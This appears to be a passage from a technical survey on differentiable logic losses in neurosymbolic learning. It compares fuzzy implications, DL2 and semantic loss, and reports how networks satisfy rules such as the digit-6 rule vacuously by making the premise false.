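Four other common formulas come from two constructions. The Kleene-Dienes and Łukasiewicz implications are based on "not P, or Q", like the Reichenbach implication, but compute "or" differently. Kleene-Dienes takes the larger of the truth values of "not P" and Q, and Łukasiewicz adds the two values and caps the sum at 1.

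The Gödel and Goguen implications are defined from "and" instead. The rule's truth value is the largest number b for which "a and b" is no truer than c. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* calls this construction the standard choice in fuzzy logic. If "and" means multiplication, the condition is ab ≤ c, so b is c/a, or 1 if a is no larger than c. This is the Goguen implication. If "and" means the smaller of two values, the result is the Gödel implication. The Łukasiewicz implication can be derived either from "and" in this way or from "not" and "or".

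| Formula | Truth value | Premise gradient | Consequent gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach | 1 - a + ac | 1 - c | a |
| Kleene-Dienes | larger of 1 - a and c | 1 if a + c < 1, otherwise 0 | 1 if a + c > 1, otherwise 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | smaller of 1 - a + c and 1 | 1 if a > c, otherwise 0 | 1 if a > c, otherwise 0 |
| Gödel | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c | 0 | 1 if a > c, otherwise 0 |
| Goguen | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c/a | c/a² if a > c, otherwise 0 | 1/a if a > c, otherwise 0 |

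The next table gives the two gradients at three starting points (a, c). The push down on the premise is before the slash, and the push up on the consequent is after it.

| Formula | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach | 0.8 / 0.9 | 0.5 / 0.6 | 0.9 / 0.2 |
| Kleene-Dienes | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Gödel | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
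| Goguen | 0.25 / 1.11 | 1.39 / 1.67 | 2.5 / 5 |

If training moves a and c directly, as in the earlier calculation for the Reichenbach formula, these slopes lead to the following end points.

| Formula | From (0.9, 0.2) | From (0.6, 0.5) | From (0.2, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach | (0.41, 1) | (0.33, 1) | (0, 0.12) |
| Kleene-Dienes | (0.9, 1) | (0.6, 1) | (0, 0.1) |
| Łukasiewicz | (0.55, 0.55) | (0.55, 0.55) | (0.15, 0.15) |
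| Gödel | (0.9, 0.9) | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.2) |
| Goguen | (0.65, 0.65) | (0.55, 0.55) | (0.16, 0.16) |

### Kleene-Dienes and Łukasiewicz

The Kleene-Dienes implication has the same dividing line as Reichenbach's, a + c = 1, but training moves only one of the two scores. Above the line, the consequent rises to 1 and the premise keeps its full truth value, which is an improvement on the Reichenbach formula. Below the line, the premise falls to 0 and the consequent gets no gradient. Van Krieken and colleagues call the choice of which score moves somewhat arbitrary, since a tiny difference in the starting scores can reverse it. The formula also makes the corner effect worse. In the invented batch of one raven and 99 other objects, it pushes 99 premises down and one consequent up, so consequents get 1% of the gradient instead of 6%.

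With the Łukasiewicz implication, a and c approach each other at equal speed and stop where they meet, halfway between their starting values. A network that classifies a bird as a white raven with full certainty, at (1, 0), ends at (0.5, 0.5). The formula gives the rule a truth value of 1 there, although the network's outputs no longer indicate whether the bird is a raven or whether it is black.

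With sigmoid scores, the premise can lose more than half of its truth value, which is the most it can lose in this calculation. In the earlier example, the network scores a turned 6 at 0.95 for "9" and the upright image at 0.01 for "6". The premise again changes more than the conclusion, and the two scores meet at about 0.03. The network again no longer recognizes the turned image as a 9 and has learned almost nothing about the upright 6.

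The line a + c = 1 matters for the Łukasiewicz implication too, because the two scores meet above one half only if their sum starts above 1. The line matters for all three formulas because they give a rule the same value as its contrapositive, here "if it is not black, it is not a raven". *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* proves that the gradients then have the same symmetry, so making the premise false and making the consequent true are mirror images across this line. A formula can favour the consequent only if it gives the two equivalent statements different values.

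### Gödel and Goguen

The Gödel and Goguen implications give them different values. Training with the Gödel implication never changes the premise's value a, because a only determines whether the rule counts as satisfied. When a is above c, training raises c until it reaches a. For the turned 6, which starts at (0.95, 0.01), training ends at (0.95, 0.95), which is the intended correction.

The Goguen implication pushes the premise down, but always less than it pushes the consequent up, in the ratio c to a. From the same start with sigmoid scores, the premise and consequent both end at about 0.87. On a single example where the premise is true and the network has missed the consequent, these two formulas therefore avoid the degenerate satisfaction that the other three produce.

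The trouble comes from examples whose premise is false. Van Krieken and colleagues consider a network that scores an object 0.1 for "raven" and 0 for "black". By these scores, the object is probably neither, and it may well be a white shoe. The Gödel implication still pushes "black" up with a full gradient of 1. The Goguen implication pushes it up with a gradient of 10, because it divides by the truth value of the premise. This is the reverse of modus ponens, where we should infer little about the consequent from a doubtful premise.

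One shoe may do little damage, because its "black" score only has to rise to 0.1. But the network computes every score from the same parameters, so the damage adds up over a training set. The sum of logarithms, the aggregator used in the MNIST experiments, makes this worse. When a is above c, the logarithm of the Gödel truth value is log c, and maximising log c is ordinary cross-entropy training on an example labelled "black". A shoe that scores 0.1 for "raven" and 0.01 for "black" therefore trains the network as if the shoe were labelled black, until its "black" score reaches its "raven" score.

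All the formulas that require a > c for a gradient also give no training signal on at least half of all possible pairs of scores. Van Krieken and colleagues give the example of a = 0.499 and c = 0.5, where both scores are uncertain and training on the rule could still be useful, but the gradient is zero.

### Results on the "same digit" task

*Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* compared all five formulas on the "same digit" rules, with labels for 1% of the images. Training without rules reached 95.0%.

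| Formula | Accuracy on digits | Consequent share | Correct-update ratio, consequents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 97.0% | 50% | 3% |
| Reichenbach | 96.9% | 8% | 85% |
| Kleene-Dienes | 96.1% | 10% | 88% |
| Goguen | 94.0% | 86% | 1% |
| Gödel | 90.6% | 100% | 7% |

The shares for Łukasiewicz and Gödel follow from the formulas and would be the same on any data, but the accuracies are empirical. The two formulas that favour the consequent did worse than using no rules, and the Gödel implication nearly doubled the number of errors. Almost all of their upward pushes were on consequents that were actually false.

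The comparison between Łukasiewicz and Gödel is the most informative, because their consequent gradients are identical and only the premise gradient differs. Removing the premise gradient lowered accuracy by 6.4 points. Van Krieken and colleagues conclude that the rules are useful here only with the premise gradient, probably because it also limits the harm done by the consequent gradient. On the shoe at (0.1, 0), the Łukasiewicz implication lowers "raven" while it raises "black", so the gradient becomes zero when both reach 0.05. The Gödel implication moves only "black", which has to rise to 0.1.

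The split was the same in their longer study, which used slightly different settings. Gödel reached 90.5% and Goguen 93.6%, both below the baseline of 95.2%, while the other three ranged from 95.7% to 96.3%. The differences among those three are too small to rank them with confidence.

Both comparisons used rules whose premises are false for most pairs of images. In the MNIST 6 task, the premise is always true, so every update that raises the consequent's truth value is correct, and the calculation from (0.95, 0.01) suggests that the ranking of the formulas could reverse. The best formula therefore depends on how often the premise is true, which may be unknown for unlabelled data.

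### DL2 and other differentiable logics

DL2, which Fischer and colleagues introduced in 2019, is an alternative to fuzzy logics. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) describes a trade-off between respecting the laws of logic and having functions that train well, with fuzzy logics at one extreme and DL2 at the other. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) explains that DL2 is built around comparisons between quantities, which are common in machine learning requirements such as robustness.

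Because DL2 multiplies the penalties for "not P" and "Q", a false premise satisfies the rule in DL2 too. Comparisons can make the premise easier to falsify, because a score only has to fall to the threshold rather than to zero. Suppose the rule is "if the score for 9 is above 0.5, the score for 6 is at least 0.5", and each penalty is the distance by which its comparison fails. If the scores start at 0.8 and 0.1, the penalties are 0.3 and 0.4. If training adjusts both scores directly, the smaller penalty reaches zero first, and training stops with the score for 9 at 0.5 and the score for 6 at only 0.24.

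### The probability that a material implication holds

Neural networks usually output probabilities, so one could drop fuzzy logic and ask how probable it is that the rule holds. Let A be the event that the premise is true and C the event that the consequent is true. The material implication fails only if A happens and C does not, which has the probability P(A) × (1 - P(C given A)). Subtracting this from 1 gives:

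P(not A, or C) = 1 - P(A) + P(A) × P(C given A)

This holds whatever the relation between A and C, and it already contains the loophole. Suppose 1% of objects are ravens and a network reports 20% of those ravens as black. The material implication then has probability 0.992. Raising the share reported as black to 60% brings it to 0.996, but so does recognising only half as many ravens.

Calculating this probability from the scores a and c alone requires an assumption about how A and C depend on each other, and three of the formulas give the same probability under different assumptions. If A and C are independent for a given input, P(C given A) is c, and the result is 1 - a + ac, the Reichenbach formula. If A and C overlap as much as their probabilities allow, the result is the Łukasiewicz formula, and if they overlap as little as possible, it is the Kleene-Dienes formula.

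### Semantic loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, built a logic loss on this idea. Imagine drawing "true" or "false" for each statement at random, independently, with the network's scores as the probabilities. Semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the result satisfies the rule. For "if P then Q", three outcomes do:

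- both statements are true, with probability ac;
- the premise is false and the consequent is true, with probability (1 - a)c;
- both are false, with probability (1 - a)(1 - c).

The last two add up to 1 - a, so the total is 1 - a + ac and semantic loss is -log(1 - a + ac). Like the sum of logarithms, semantic loss divides both gradients by the rule's truth value. For one rule on one example, the scores therefore follow the same path as under the plain Reichenbach formula, but faster. At a = 0.8 and c = 0.1, the truth value is 0.28, so both scores move about 3.6 times as fast. Over many examples, semantic loss for this rule equals the sum of logarithms, so it has the same corner effect.

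Van Krieken and colleagues prove in their longer study that this match between semantic loss and the product formulas holds whenever no statement about a particular object occurs twice, and they name "all ravens are black" as a case where both have the same imbalance. The two can differ when a statement is repeated. For "P, and not both P and Q", with scores of 0.8 for P and 0.5 for Q, the product formulas give 0.8 × (1 - 0.4) = 0.48. Semantic loss gives the correct value, 0.4, which is the probability that P is true and Q is false, the only case where the formula is true. But the number of outcomes to add up can grow exponentially with the number of statements, so complicated rules need special algorithms.

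Xu and colleagues derived their loss from a list of requirements and proved that, up to a constant factor, no other function meets them all. Under these requirements, any output that satisfies the rule, including the misclassified raven, has zero loss. Logically equivalent formulas also have the same loss, so rewriting the rule in an equivalent form cannot steer training toward making the consequent true. Both properties are sensible for a measure of whether a rule holds, but a loss that prevents degenerate satisfaction has to measure more than that.

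### Does the independence assumption cause the problem?

Semantic loss treats the statements as independent, and researchers have disputed how much harm this does. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a traffic light that cannot be red and green at once. That constraint is "if the light is red, it is not green", and under independence its probability is 1 - P(red) × P(green), which is the Reichenbach formula again. It reaches 1 only if the network assigns red or green a probability of 0, even when nothing in the image favors one over the other.

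They prove more generally that, with independent scores, semantic loss reaches its minimum only when the network is certain about enough statements that those statements alone guarantee the rule. For "if P then Q", the network must be certain that P is false or certain that Q is true. A network that instead gives a probability to each combination of P and Q can satisfy the rule and still be undecided between "a black raven" and "a white thing that is not a raven", which would be reasonable if it were shown a puzzling picture of a white raven.

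Training can push a network towards one combination even when the network is able to stay undecided. Zombori and colleagues proved that when a single-layer network scores all combinations with one softmax and several are acceptable, each training step makes the likeliest acceptable combination more likely relative to the others. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) draw on this result in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, and saw the effect in a deeper network that judged traffic lights made from MNIST images. One allowed combination took most of the probability whichever allowed input the network received.

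Giving up independence lets a network express doubt, but it doesn't by itself protect the premise. Suppose the combinations start with the probabilities that independent scores would give them. "Both true" then has probability ac and "both false" has (1 - a)(1 - c), so the first is larger exactly when a + c is above 1, the same dividing line as before. For the turned 6 at (0.95, 0.01), the two values are about 0.01 and 0.05, so "both false" gains probability relative to the intended answer, "both true".

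Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires attribute the bias towards certainty to training only on inputs that satisfy the constraint. Their network with separate sigmoid scores also saw inputs labelled as violations, with both lights on, and it showed no such bias. Such examples would protect a premise. On an input known to break the rule, the loss is -log(a(1 - c)), or -log a - log(1 - c), which is the same as labelling the premise true and the consequent false. A network that always answers "not a raven" would incur a high loss on that input. But a rule that always holds has no violations to train on. In the digit task, every image of a 6 turns into a 9, so this protection is unavailable.

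### Conditional probability instead

Making the premise less probable raises the probability of the material implication but not the conditional probability P(C given A), which is the share of ravens that are black. In the earlier example, this share is 20% whether the network recognises all the ravens or a random half of them. The conditional probability therefore seems a natural quantity to maximise instead. The rest of this analysis follows from its definition, not from an experiment.

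For a single input with independent scores, P(C given A) is just c. Maximising it would raise "black" on every object, shoes included. To restrict the push to ravens, one can weight each object by its premise score and compute the conditional probability over a whole batch:

(sum of all a × c) / (sum of all a)

The slope of this ratio, m, with respect to one object's consequent is that object's a divided by the sum of all a. Its slope with respect to the object's premise is (c - m) divided by the same sum. Training therefore lowers a premise only if its consequent is less true than average, and raises it otherwise. Multiplying all the premise scores by the same factor doesn't change m, so this formula removes the general pressure to lower premises.

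In the batch with one raven at (0.9, 0.2) and 99 other objects at (0.05, 0.05), m is about 0.07. The raven's consequent, 0.2, is above m, so the gradient now pushes its premise up slightly. Consequents receive about 71% of the gradient, compared with 6% for the plain average of the Reichenbach formula.

Dividing by the sum of the premise scores is unstable when true premises are rare. If every score is zero, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. If the scores are merely tiny, the division magnifies small differences between them. Suppose one object in a thousand is a raven and each batch has 100 objects. About nine batches in ten then contain no raven, but the consequent gradients in each of them still add up to 1. In those batches, all of that gradient pushes the model to call non-ravens black, much as with the Gödel implication.

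A network can still exploit the ratio selectively. Lowering all premises together does not raise the ratio, but lowering "raven" only for the birds that the network does not classify as black does. The ratio reaches its maximum of 1 if the network assigns "raven" to a single bird that it confidently classifies as black and to no others, even though it then misses every raven in bad light.

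## How a false-premise pass is measured and what experiments found

The percentage of inputs on which a trained network satisfies a rule does not show whether the network made the consequent true or the premise false. Li and colleagues measured how often trained networks obeyed the digit rule on images of real 6s. A network trained with semantic loss obeyed it on 97.0% of the images but recognised 0% of the 6s. A network trained with their own method obeyed it on 98.9% of the images and recognised 97.7% of the 6s.

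### Counting the two parts separately

Li and colleagues therefore report a rate for each way of satisfying the rule. One is the share of images on which the network makes the premise false, here by not answering "9" for the turned image. The other is the share on which it makes the consequent true, by answering "6" for the upright image. An image can count towards both rates, so:

rule satisfied = premise false + consequent true - both

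For the network trained with semantic loss, this gives 97.0 = 97.0 + 0 - 0. The network satisfied the rule only on images where it made the premise false.

A high rate of false premises is an error in this test because the network should answer "9" for every turned 6. If the test had covered all ten digits, a perfect network would correctly have made the premise false on about nine images in ten. The rate measures degenerate satisfaction only on inputs whose premise is known to be true. Identifying those inputs requires labels or, as here, a test set that contains no others.

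### Counting only where the premise holds

Without such labels, one can leave out the inputs on which the network itself makes the premise false. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, did this for language. (They are a different group from the one behind the digit task.) Their models read two sentences and decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. One of their rules is that if A contradicts B, then B contradicts A. Another is that if A entails B and B contradicts C, then A contradicts C. A model broke the second rule on these sentences:

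- A: John is on a train to Berlin.
- B: John is traveling to Berlin.
- C: John is having lunch in Berlin.

They define two rates of violation:

- global violation = examples on which the model breaks a rule / all examples;
- conditional violation = examples on which the model breaks a rule / examples on which it makes a rule's premise true.

For a single rule, the conditional rate is the share of true premises whose consequent is not true. This equals one minus the conditional probability discussed above, calculated from counted answers instead of scores.

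The two rates can differ widely. BERT, a pretrained language model fine-tuned on labelled sentence pairs, broke the first rule on 18.6% of 100,000 pairs of image captions, but its conditional violation was 60.3%. Dividing the first rate by the second shows that the model predicted a contradiction, in at least one direction, for about 31% of the pairs. For the rules about three sentences, the rates were 4.7% and 14.9%.

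Li, Gupta and colleagues warn that a model can lower the global violation rate by avoiding the premise. This may have happened in their own results, even without a logic loss. They trained BERT on 5% of the labelled data, once in a single round and once in two. The second round lowered global violation from 25.3% to 22.1% but raised conditional violation from 62.4% to 67.1%. The model broke the rule less often overall only because the rule applied less often, as the share of pairs for which it predicted a contradiction fell from about 41% to 33%. The caption pairs have no labels, so it is unknown whether the contradictions it stopped predicting were correct.

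Adding logic losses for these rules lowered both rates without reducing accuracy on labelled examples. This is better evidence that a model has learned a rule than a fall in the global rate alone.

The digit results show how much the choice of rate can matter. Li and colleagues found that a network trained with DL2, which multiplies penalties, satisfied the rule on 91.3% of the 6s but recognised none of them. On the other 8.7%, it answered "9" for the turned image and something other than "6" for the upright one, so it broke the rule every time the premise held. A network trained without the rule satisfied it on 27.4% of the images and also recognised no 6s.

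| Training | Global violation | Conditional violation |
|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | 72.6% | 100% |
| With DL2 | 8.7% | 100% |

By the global rate, DL2 removed almost nine tenths of the violations. By the conditional rate it removed none.

Like the conditional probability, the conditional rate is undefined if the network never makes the premise true, and it improves if the network makes the premise false only on inputs where the conclusion would fail. Reporting the rate together with the share of inputs on which the premise holds reveals the first problem and gives some sign of the second.

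Li, Gupta and colleagues also write an ordinary labelled example as a rule, "if true, then the answer is Y". The model cannot make this premise false, so labelled examples lack the loophole. In this case, the two rates both equal the model's error rate.

### Vacuity detection in hardware verification

Engineers who verify computer chips met the same problem in the 1990s. Their model checkers are programs that examine every possible behaviour of a design and either confirm a property or return a counterexample. Suppose the property is that the circuit acknowledges each request it receives. If a mistake elsewhere prevents requests from ever arriving, the model checker still confirms the property, and the engineer doesn't learn whether the circuit would acknowledge a request.

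The standard check, which Purandare and Somenzi describe in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, is to look for passing properties that would still hold if strengthened. For example, "no request ever arrives" is stronger than "each request gets an acknowledgement", so if the design passes the stronger property too, the original pass was vacuous. Purandare and Somenzi credit Beer and colleagues with the seminal paper, which gave an efficient algorithm for a restricted set of properties, and Kupferman and Vardi with the extension to more expressive ones.

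The same check works on a trained network, but it gives a percentage instead of a pass or fail. The stronger version of the digit rule is "the turned image is never a 9", and the network satisfies it whenever the premise of the original rule is false. With DL2, the original rule and the stronger one both hold on 91.3% of the 6s, so every pass had a false premise. With the method that Li and colleagues propose, the original rule holds on 98.9% and the stronger one on 49.7%.

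A vacuous pass is not always a fault. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites studies reporting that verifiers do not regard every vacuity found in practical applications as a problem. For instance, a chip that lacks an optional feature rightly never receives requests for that feature, so a rule about those requests passes vacuously. Some definitions of vacuity also require so much computation that a user may wait a long time for results of no interest.

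Unlike model checking, training can itself produce a vacuous pass, because it changes the network in whatever direction lowers the loss. A model checker does not change the design, so a vacuous pass there is an accident that an engineer can find and repair.

### Existing systems on the digit-6 task

Li and colleagues trained a small image network for 60 passes through the data and averaged the results of five runs. They tested DL2, semantic loss, two versions of Nandwani and colleagues' PD method, and DeepProbLog, which connects a network to a probabilistic logic program.

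Takemura and Inoue reran the task with a similar network, making 5 passes over 10,000 training examples in each of 10 runs. They compared their own method with a plain network and six existing systems. Three of these systems, Logic Tensor Networks, NeurASP and DeepStochLog, were not in the earlier test. NeurASP computes gradients using a logic solver, and DeepStochLog expresses rules as a grammar with probabilities.

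The table gives both rates on real 6s in the test data. A dash means that the system was not in that experiment.

| System | Li and colleagues: premise false | Li and colleagues: 6 recognised | Takemura and Inoue: premise false | Takemura and Inoue: 6 recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, no rule | 27.4% | 0% | 33.0% | 0% |
| PD, version 1 | 44.2% | 0% | – | – |
| PD, version 2 | 63.1% | 0% | – | – |
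| DL2 | 91.3% | 0% | – | – |
| DeepProbLog | 78.0% | 0% | 93.7% | 0% |
| Semantic loss | 97.0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| NeurASP | – | – | 98.8% | 0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | – | – | 99.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepStochLog | – | – | 35.0% | 97.7% |

The plain network, trained without the rule, is the right point of comparison. A handwritten 6 turned upside down does not look exactly like a handwritten 9, and the plain network already misses about three in ten of them. The effect of the rule is the rise above that level, which ranges from about 17 points for the first version of PD to about 70 for semantic loss. Every system with such a rise recognised few or no 6s. The 0% alone would prove little, because the plain network also has it.

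Most of this does not show in overall accuracy. DL2 reached 89.3% on all ten digits, against 89.4% without the rule. About 9.6% of the MNIST test images are 6s, so missing all of them accounts for all but 1.1 points of DL2's error, and it must still have recognised roughly nine in ten upright 9s. The network therefore learned to tell turned 6s from real 9s, and avoided the answer "9" only for the turned 6s. Here, labels for inputs that merely resemble the ones the rule covers did not stop the network from making the premise false.

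Other systems caused more widespread errors. In the rerun, accuracy fell to 60.5% with Logic Tensor Networks, compared with 88.4% for the plain network. Missing every 9 and most of the 6s would explain only about half of the Logic Tensor Networks errors. Accuracy with semantic loss fell to 76.1%. Takemura and Inoue explain that semantic loss moved probability from "9" to all the other digits without settling on any of them.

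DeepStochLog is the exception, and the reason is unclear. Takemura and Inoue credit its probabilistic exploration, but they did not test that effect in isolation. They also wrote the rule differently for different systems. In their code listings, DeepProbLog gets the rule as "the turned image is one of the digits 0 to 8, or the upright image is a 6", whereas DeepStochLog gets a grammar that reads a turned 9 as a 6. The grammar may direct training towards the consequent more than the system does.

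The two experiments also gave very different results for the method Li and colleagues propose. It recognised 97.7% of the 6s in their own test but 0% in the rerun, where it made the premise false on 96.9% of them. The shorter training is an obvious possible cause, though nobody has tested this. Results on this task evidently depend on training settings as well as on the form of the loss.

### The task in reverse, and on other digits

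Takemura and Inoue repeated the experiment without labels for the 9s, using the rule "if the turned image is a 6, the upright image is a 9".

| System | Premise false | 9 recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network, no rule | 18.1% | 0% |
| DeepProbLog | 31.2% | 0% |
| Semantic loss | 99.0% | 0% |
| NeurASP | 99.3% | 0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 100% | 0% |
| DeepStochLog | 99.0% | 96.2% |

Semantic loss, NeurASP and Logic Tensor Networks behaved as before, but DeepProbLog made the premise false on fewer than a third of the images and still learned no 9s. It mostly broke the rule, so a model can fail to learn a rule's consequent without any degenerate satisfaction.

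DeepStochLog shows the opposite combination. It recognised nearly all the 9s but almost never answered "6" for a turned 9. The consequent was therefore true and the premise false on the same images, although both should have been true. Someone who checked only whether the network had learned the missing digit would have missed the false premise. The earlier calculation for the Reichenbach formula allows for this result, because the premise's truth value keeps falling while the consequent's rises.

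The effect is not limited to MNIST, since both groups also found it on USPS, a collection of handwritten digits from the American postal service. The missing 6 is a weak test of degenerate satisfaction there, because the plain network already avoided "9" on 92.3% of the turned 6s in the rerun and on 81.1% in the original. The missing 9 is a fairer test, because the plain network's rate was only 26.0%. The rate rose to between 92.9% and 100% for NeurASP, semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks, and none of the three recognised any 9s.

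How far it extends beyond digits is much less certain. The digit task is close to a worst case because the consequent has no labels, there is only one rule, and the premise is true on every image that the rule covers. Takemura and Inoue say that their findings still need validation on more complex problems, such as real-world vision. In the other tasks of Li and colleagues, the existing methods often failed to get the network to obey the rule in the first place, so the question of how it obeys the rule hardly arises. With labels for 2% of the handwritten arithmetic, for example, a network trained without the rule about adjacent operators satisfied it on 64.0% of the formulas, while the three existing methods that trained on the rule satisfied it on 57.5% to 63.2%.

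### A rule about colours and shapes

In the digit task, every input made the rule's premise true. He and colleagues built an example in which most inputs are unrelated to the rule. Their data form four clusters: blue circles, green squares, red triangles and grey stars. A small network predicts the colour and shape of each point, but the training data label only the shapes. They then added one rule, "if it is blue, it is a circle", using the Reichenbach formula.

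The network predicted the colours correctly at first, and its predictions already satisfied the rule, which was true of all the data. After training with the rule, it no longer predicted blue for any point. He et al. attribute this to the points that are neither blue nor circles, which are the majority. This is an example of the corner effect overriding correct predictions.

He and colleagues also trained a network on the reverse rule, "if it is a circle, it is blue". The premise is now a shape, and the shapes have labels, but the network still got shapes wrong. They attribute this to the logic loss overriding the task loss. Labels on the premise therefore don't guarantee that the network will classify it correctly.

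This example illustrates the effect more than it measures it. He and colleagues chose the data and the rules to make the effect visible, and they present the trained model's predictions as pictures. The rules also leave out most of what is true of the data, since colour and shape determine each other in all four clusters. If "if it is a circle, it is blue" had been added to the first rule, a labelled circle would have raised the model's prediction for "blue".

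### Reasoning shortcuts

A network can also satisfy a rule with a true premise and a true consequent and still have learned the wrong thing. It does this by swapping the concepts in the rule in a way that keeps the rule true. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut, and Takemura and Inoue call it a "cognition shortcut".

Their example is MNIST-Half, a task from Marconato and colleagues. The network sees two digit images and learns from their sum, without labels for the individual digits. The training data contain only four combinations:

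- 0 + 0 = 0
- 0 + 1 = 1
- 2 + 3 = 5
- 2 + 4 = 6

The first two sums settle what 0 and 1 look like. The other two leave three possibilities, if the network can answer only with digits from 0 to 4:

| Image shows | Intended answer | First swap | Second swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

With the first swap, the network reads "2 + 3" as 3 + 2 and "2 + 4" as 3 + 3. With the second, it reads them as 4 + 1 and 4 + 2. The sums are correct in both cases.

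The swap does not involve degenerate satisfaction, because the premise of a rule such as "if the sum is 5, the two digits add up to 5" is a label the network cannot change, and the consequent is true of the network's answers. Every rate described so far would therefore be perfect. Detecting the swap requires labels for the individual digits, at least for testing.

NeurASP classified 41.1% of the test images correctly, which is about what a network would score if it got the 0s and 1s right and swapped the other three digits in this way. The 0s and 1s make up about 41% of the MNIST test images of these five digits. Takemura and Inoue then added the combination 0 + 2 = 2, which rules out both swaps, and NeurASP's accuracy rose to 97.4%.

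Logic Tensor Networks stayed at 19.1% in all five versions of MNIST-Half, however many combinations Takemura and Inoue added. About 19.1% of the test images are 0s, so a network that labelled every image 0 would get this score. Neither swap explains the score, because a network that had swapped the digits would still classify the 1s correctly.

The two kinds of shortcut also affect different systems. NeurASP overcame the swaps once it had enough combinations, but on the digit-6 task it made the premise false on 98.8% of the images and learned no 6s. DeepStochLog learned the 6s but never got above 1.0% on MNIST-Half. An extra sum helps with swapped digits because it rules out the wrong readings. Training harder to make the consequent true would not help with swapped digits, since it is already true.

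## Methods that push training towards the consequent

Every fuzzy implication makes a rule fully true when its premise is false, so the logic loss always has a minimum there. A remedy can remove that minimum by adding a term to the loss that penalizes a false premise. It can also leave the minimum in place and change the path of training so that the consequent becomes true before the premise becomes false. Most published methods take this second approach.

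### Giving less weight to satisfied examples

Van Krieken and colleagues designed the sigmoidal implication to counter the corner effect, the downward push on premises from the many examples near (0, 0). They take a rule's truth value t under an existing formula, such as Reichenbach's, and pass it through a stretched S-shaped curve:

new truth value = ((1 + e^(s/2)) × σ(s(t - 1/2)) - 1) / (e^(s/2) - 1)

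Here σ is the sigmoid function and s sets how sharply the curve bends. The other constants ensure that 0 maps to 0 and 1 maps to 1. A more general version has a second parameter that moves the steep part of the curve to higher or lower truth values.

The curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. With s = 9, it multiplies both gradients by 2.3 when t is 0.5, but only by 0.1 when t is 0 or 1. A white shoe at (0, 0) pushes "raven" down with strength 0.1 instead of 1. But a completely broken rule also gets only a tenth of its usual push. The sum of logarithms makes up for this, because it divides the gradients by the truth value, which is close to zero for such a rule. In the invented batch of one raven and 99 other objects with scores of 0.05, the curve raises the consequent share from 6% to 10% with a plain average, and from 8% to 29% with the sum of logarithms.

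On any single example, however, the curve multiplies both gradients by the same number, as an aggregator does. A turned 6 that starts at (0.8, 0.1) therefore still ends at (0, 0.59) if training moves the two scores directly. He and colleagues likewise conclude from their formal definition that, because the curve always rises, the smoothed formula keeps the implication bias of the original.

Their own remedy, Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss (RILL), changes the weights through the loss instead of the truth value. It assumes that an example with a low loss is probably irrelevant to the rule, and there are three versions:

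- The hinge version leaves out every example whose loss is below a threshold ε and averages the rest.
- The squared version squares each loss before averaging, which multiplies both gradients by twice the loss.
- The mixed version squares only the losses below ε.

If the loss is one minus the truth value, the squared version differs from the root-mean-square aggregator only by the final square root, and the consequent's share in the invented batch is also 15%. A hinge with a threshold of 0.1 keeps only the raven and raises the share to 53%.

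He and colleagues tested RILL on sets of four images whose classes form an addition, such as 1 + 5 = 06. The knowledge base had 100 rules, one for each possible pair of digits being added. One rule is "if the first image is a 5 and the second is a 2, then the third is a 0 and the fourth is a 7". In the hardest version, the images were photographs from CIFAR-10, with each of its ten classes standing for a digit. The table gives the accuracy for two amounts of labelled data.

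| Logic loss | 8 labelled images per class | 1 labelled image per class |
|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach | 18.9% | 19.0% |
| Semantic loss | 72.7% | 67.9% |
| RILL, hinge | 85.5% | 85.8% |
| RILL, squared | 85.0% | 85.8% |
| RILL, mixed | 81.4% | 83.2% |

RILL only reweights examples, so the jump from 19% to more than 80% suggests that the corner effect caused most of the poor result here. The task suits the method because each addition makes the premise of exactly one rule true and the other 99 premises false. The paper's discussion describes the squared version as the weakest, but on this task the mixed version performed worst at every amount of labelled data.

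RILL was also more robust than the other losses when He and colleagues removed up to 60 of the 100 rules. With many rules missing, accuracy on the MNIST version fell when ε was below about 0.001, presumably because irrelevant examples counted again. As ε rose above that value, accuracy declined slowly, which they attribute to losing some useful examples. They also tested the sigmoidal implication on the addition tasks and report that implication bias still harmed it.

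The gains were much smaller on CIFAR-100, where rules such as "if it is a shark, it is a fish" link classes to groups. With one labelled image per class, the best version of RILL reached 23.6%, against 23.0% without rules. Results varied by almost a percentage point between runs, so this difference could be due to chance.

### Does a low loss mean that an example is irrelevant?

The assumption behind RILL can fail in both directions. The table shows the effect of a hinge with ε = 0.1 on four objects, with a(1 - c) as the loss.

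| Object | Scores (a, c) | Loss | Effect of the hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| white shoe | (0.05, 0.05) | 0.05 | leaves it out, correctly |
| black raven, recognised | (0.95, 0.95) | 0.05 | leaves it out, harmlessly |
| black raven in bad light, not recognised | (0.05, 0.05) | 0.05 | leaves it out, although the rule applies |
| grey pigeon, mistaken for a raven | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.72 | keeps it, although the rule does not apply |

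Keeping the pigeon is useful because the push on the premise corrects the mistake. The real failure is leaving out the unrecognised raven, which happens because the loss depends only on the network's current outputs, and these are the same for that raven and the shoe.

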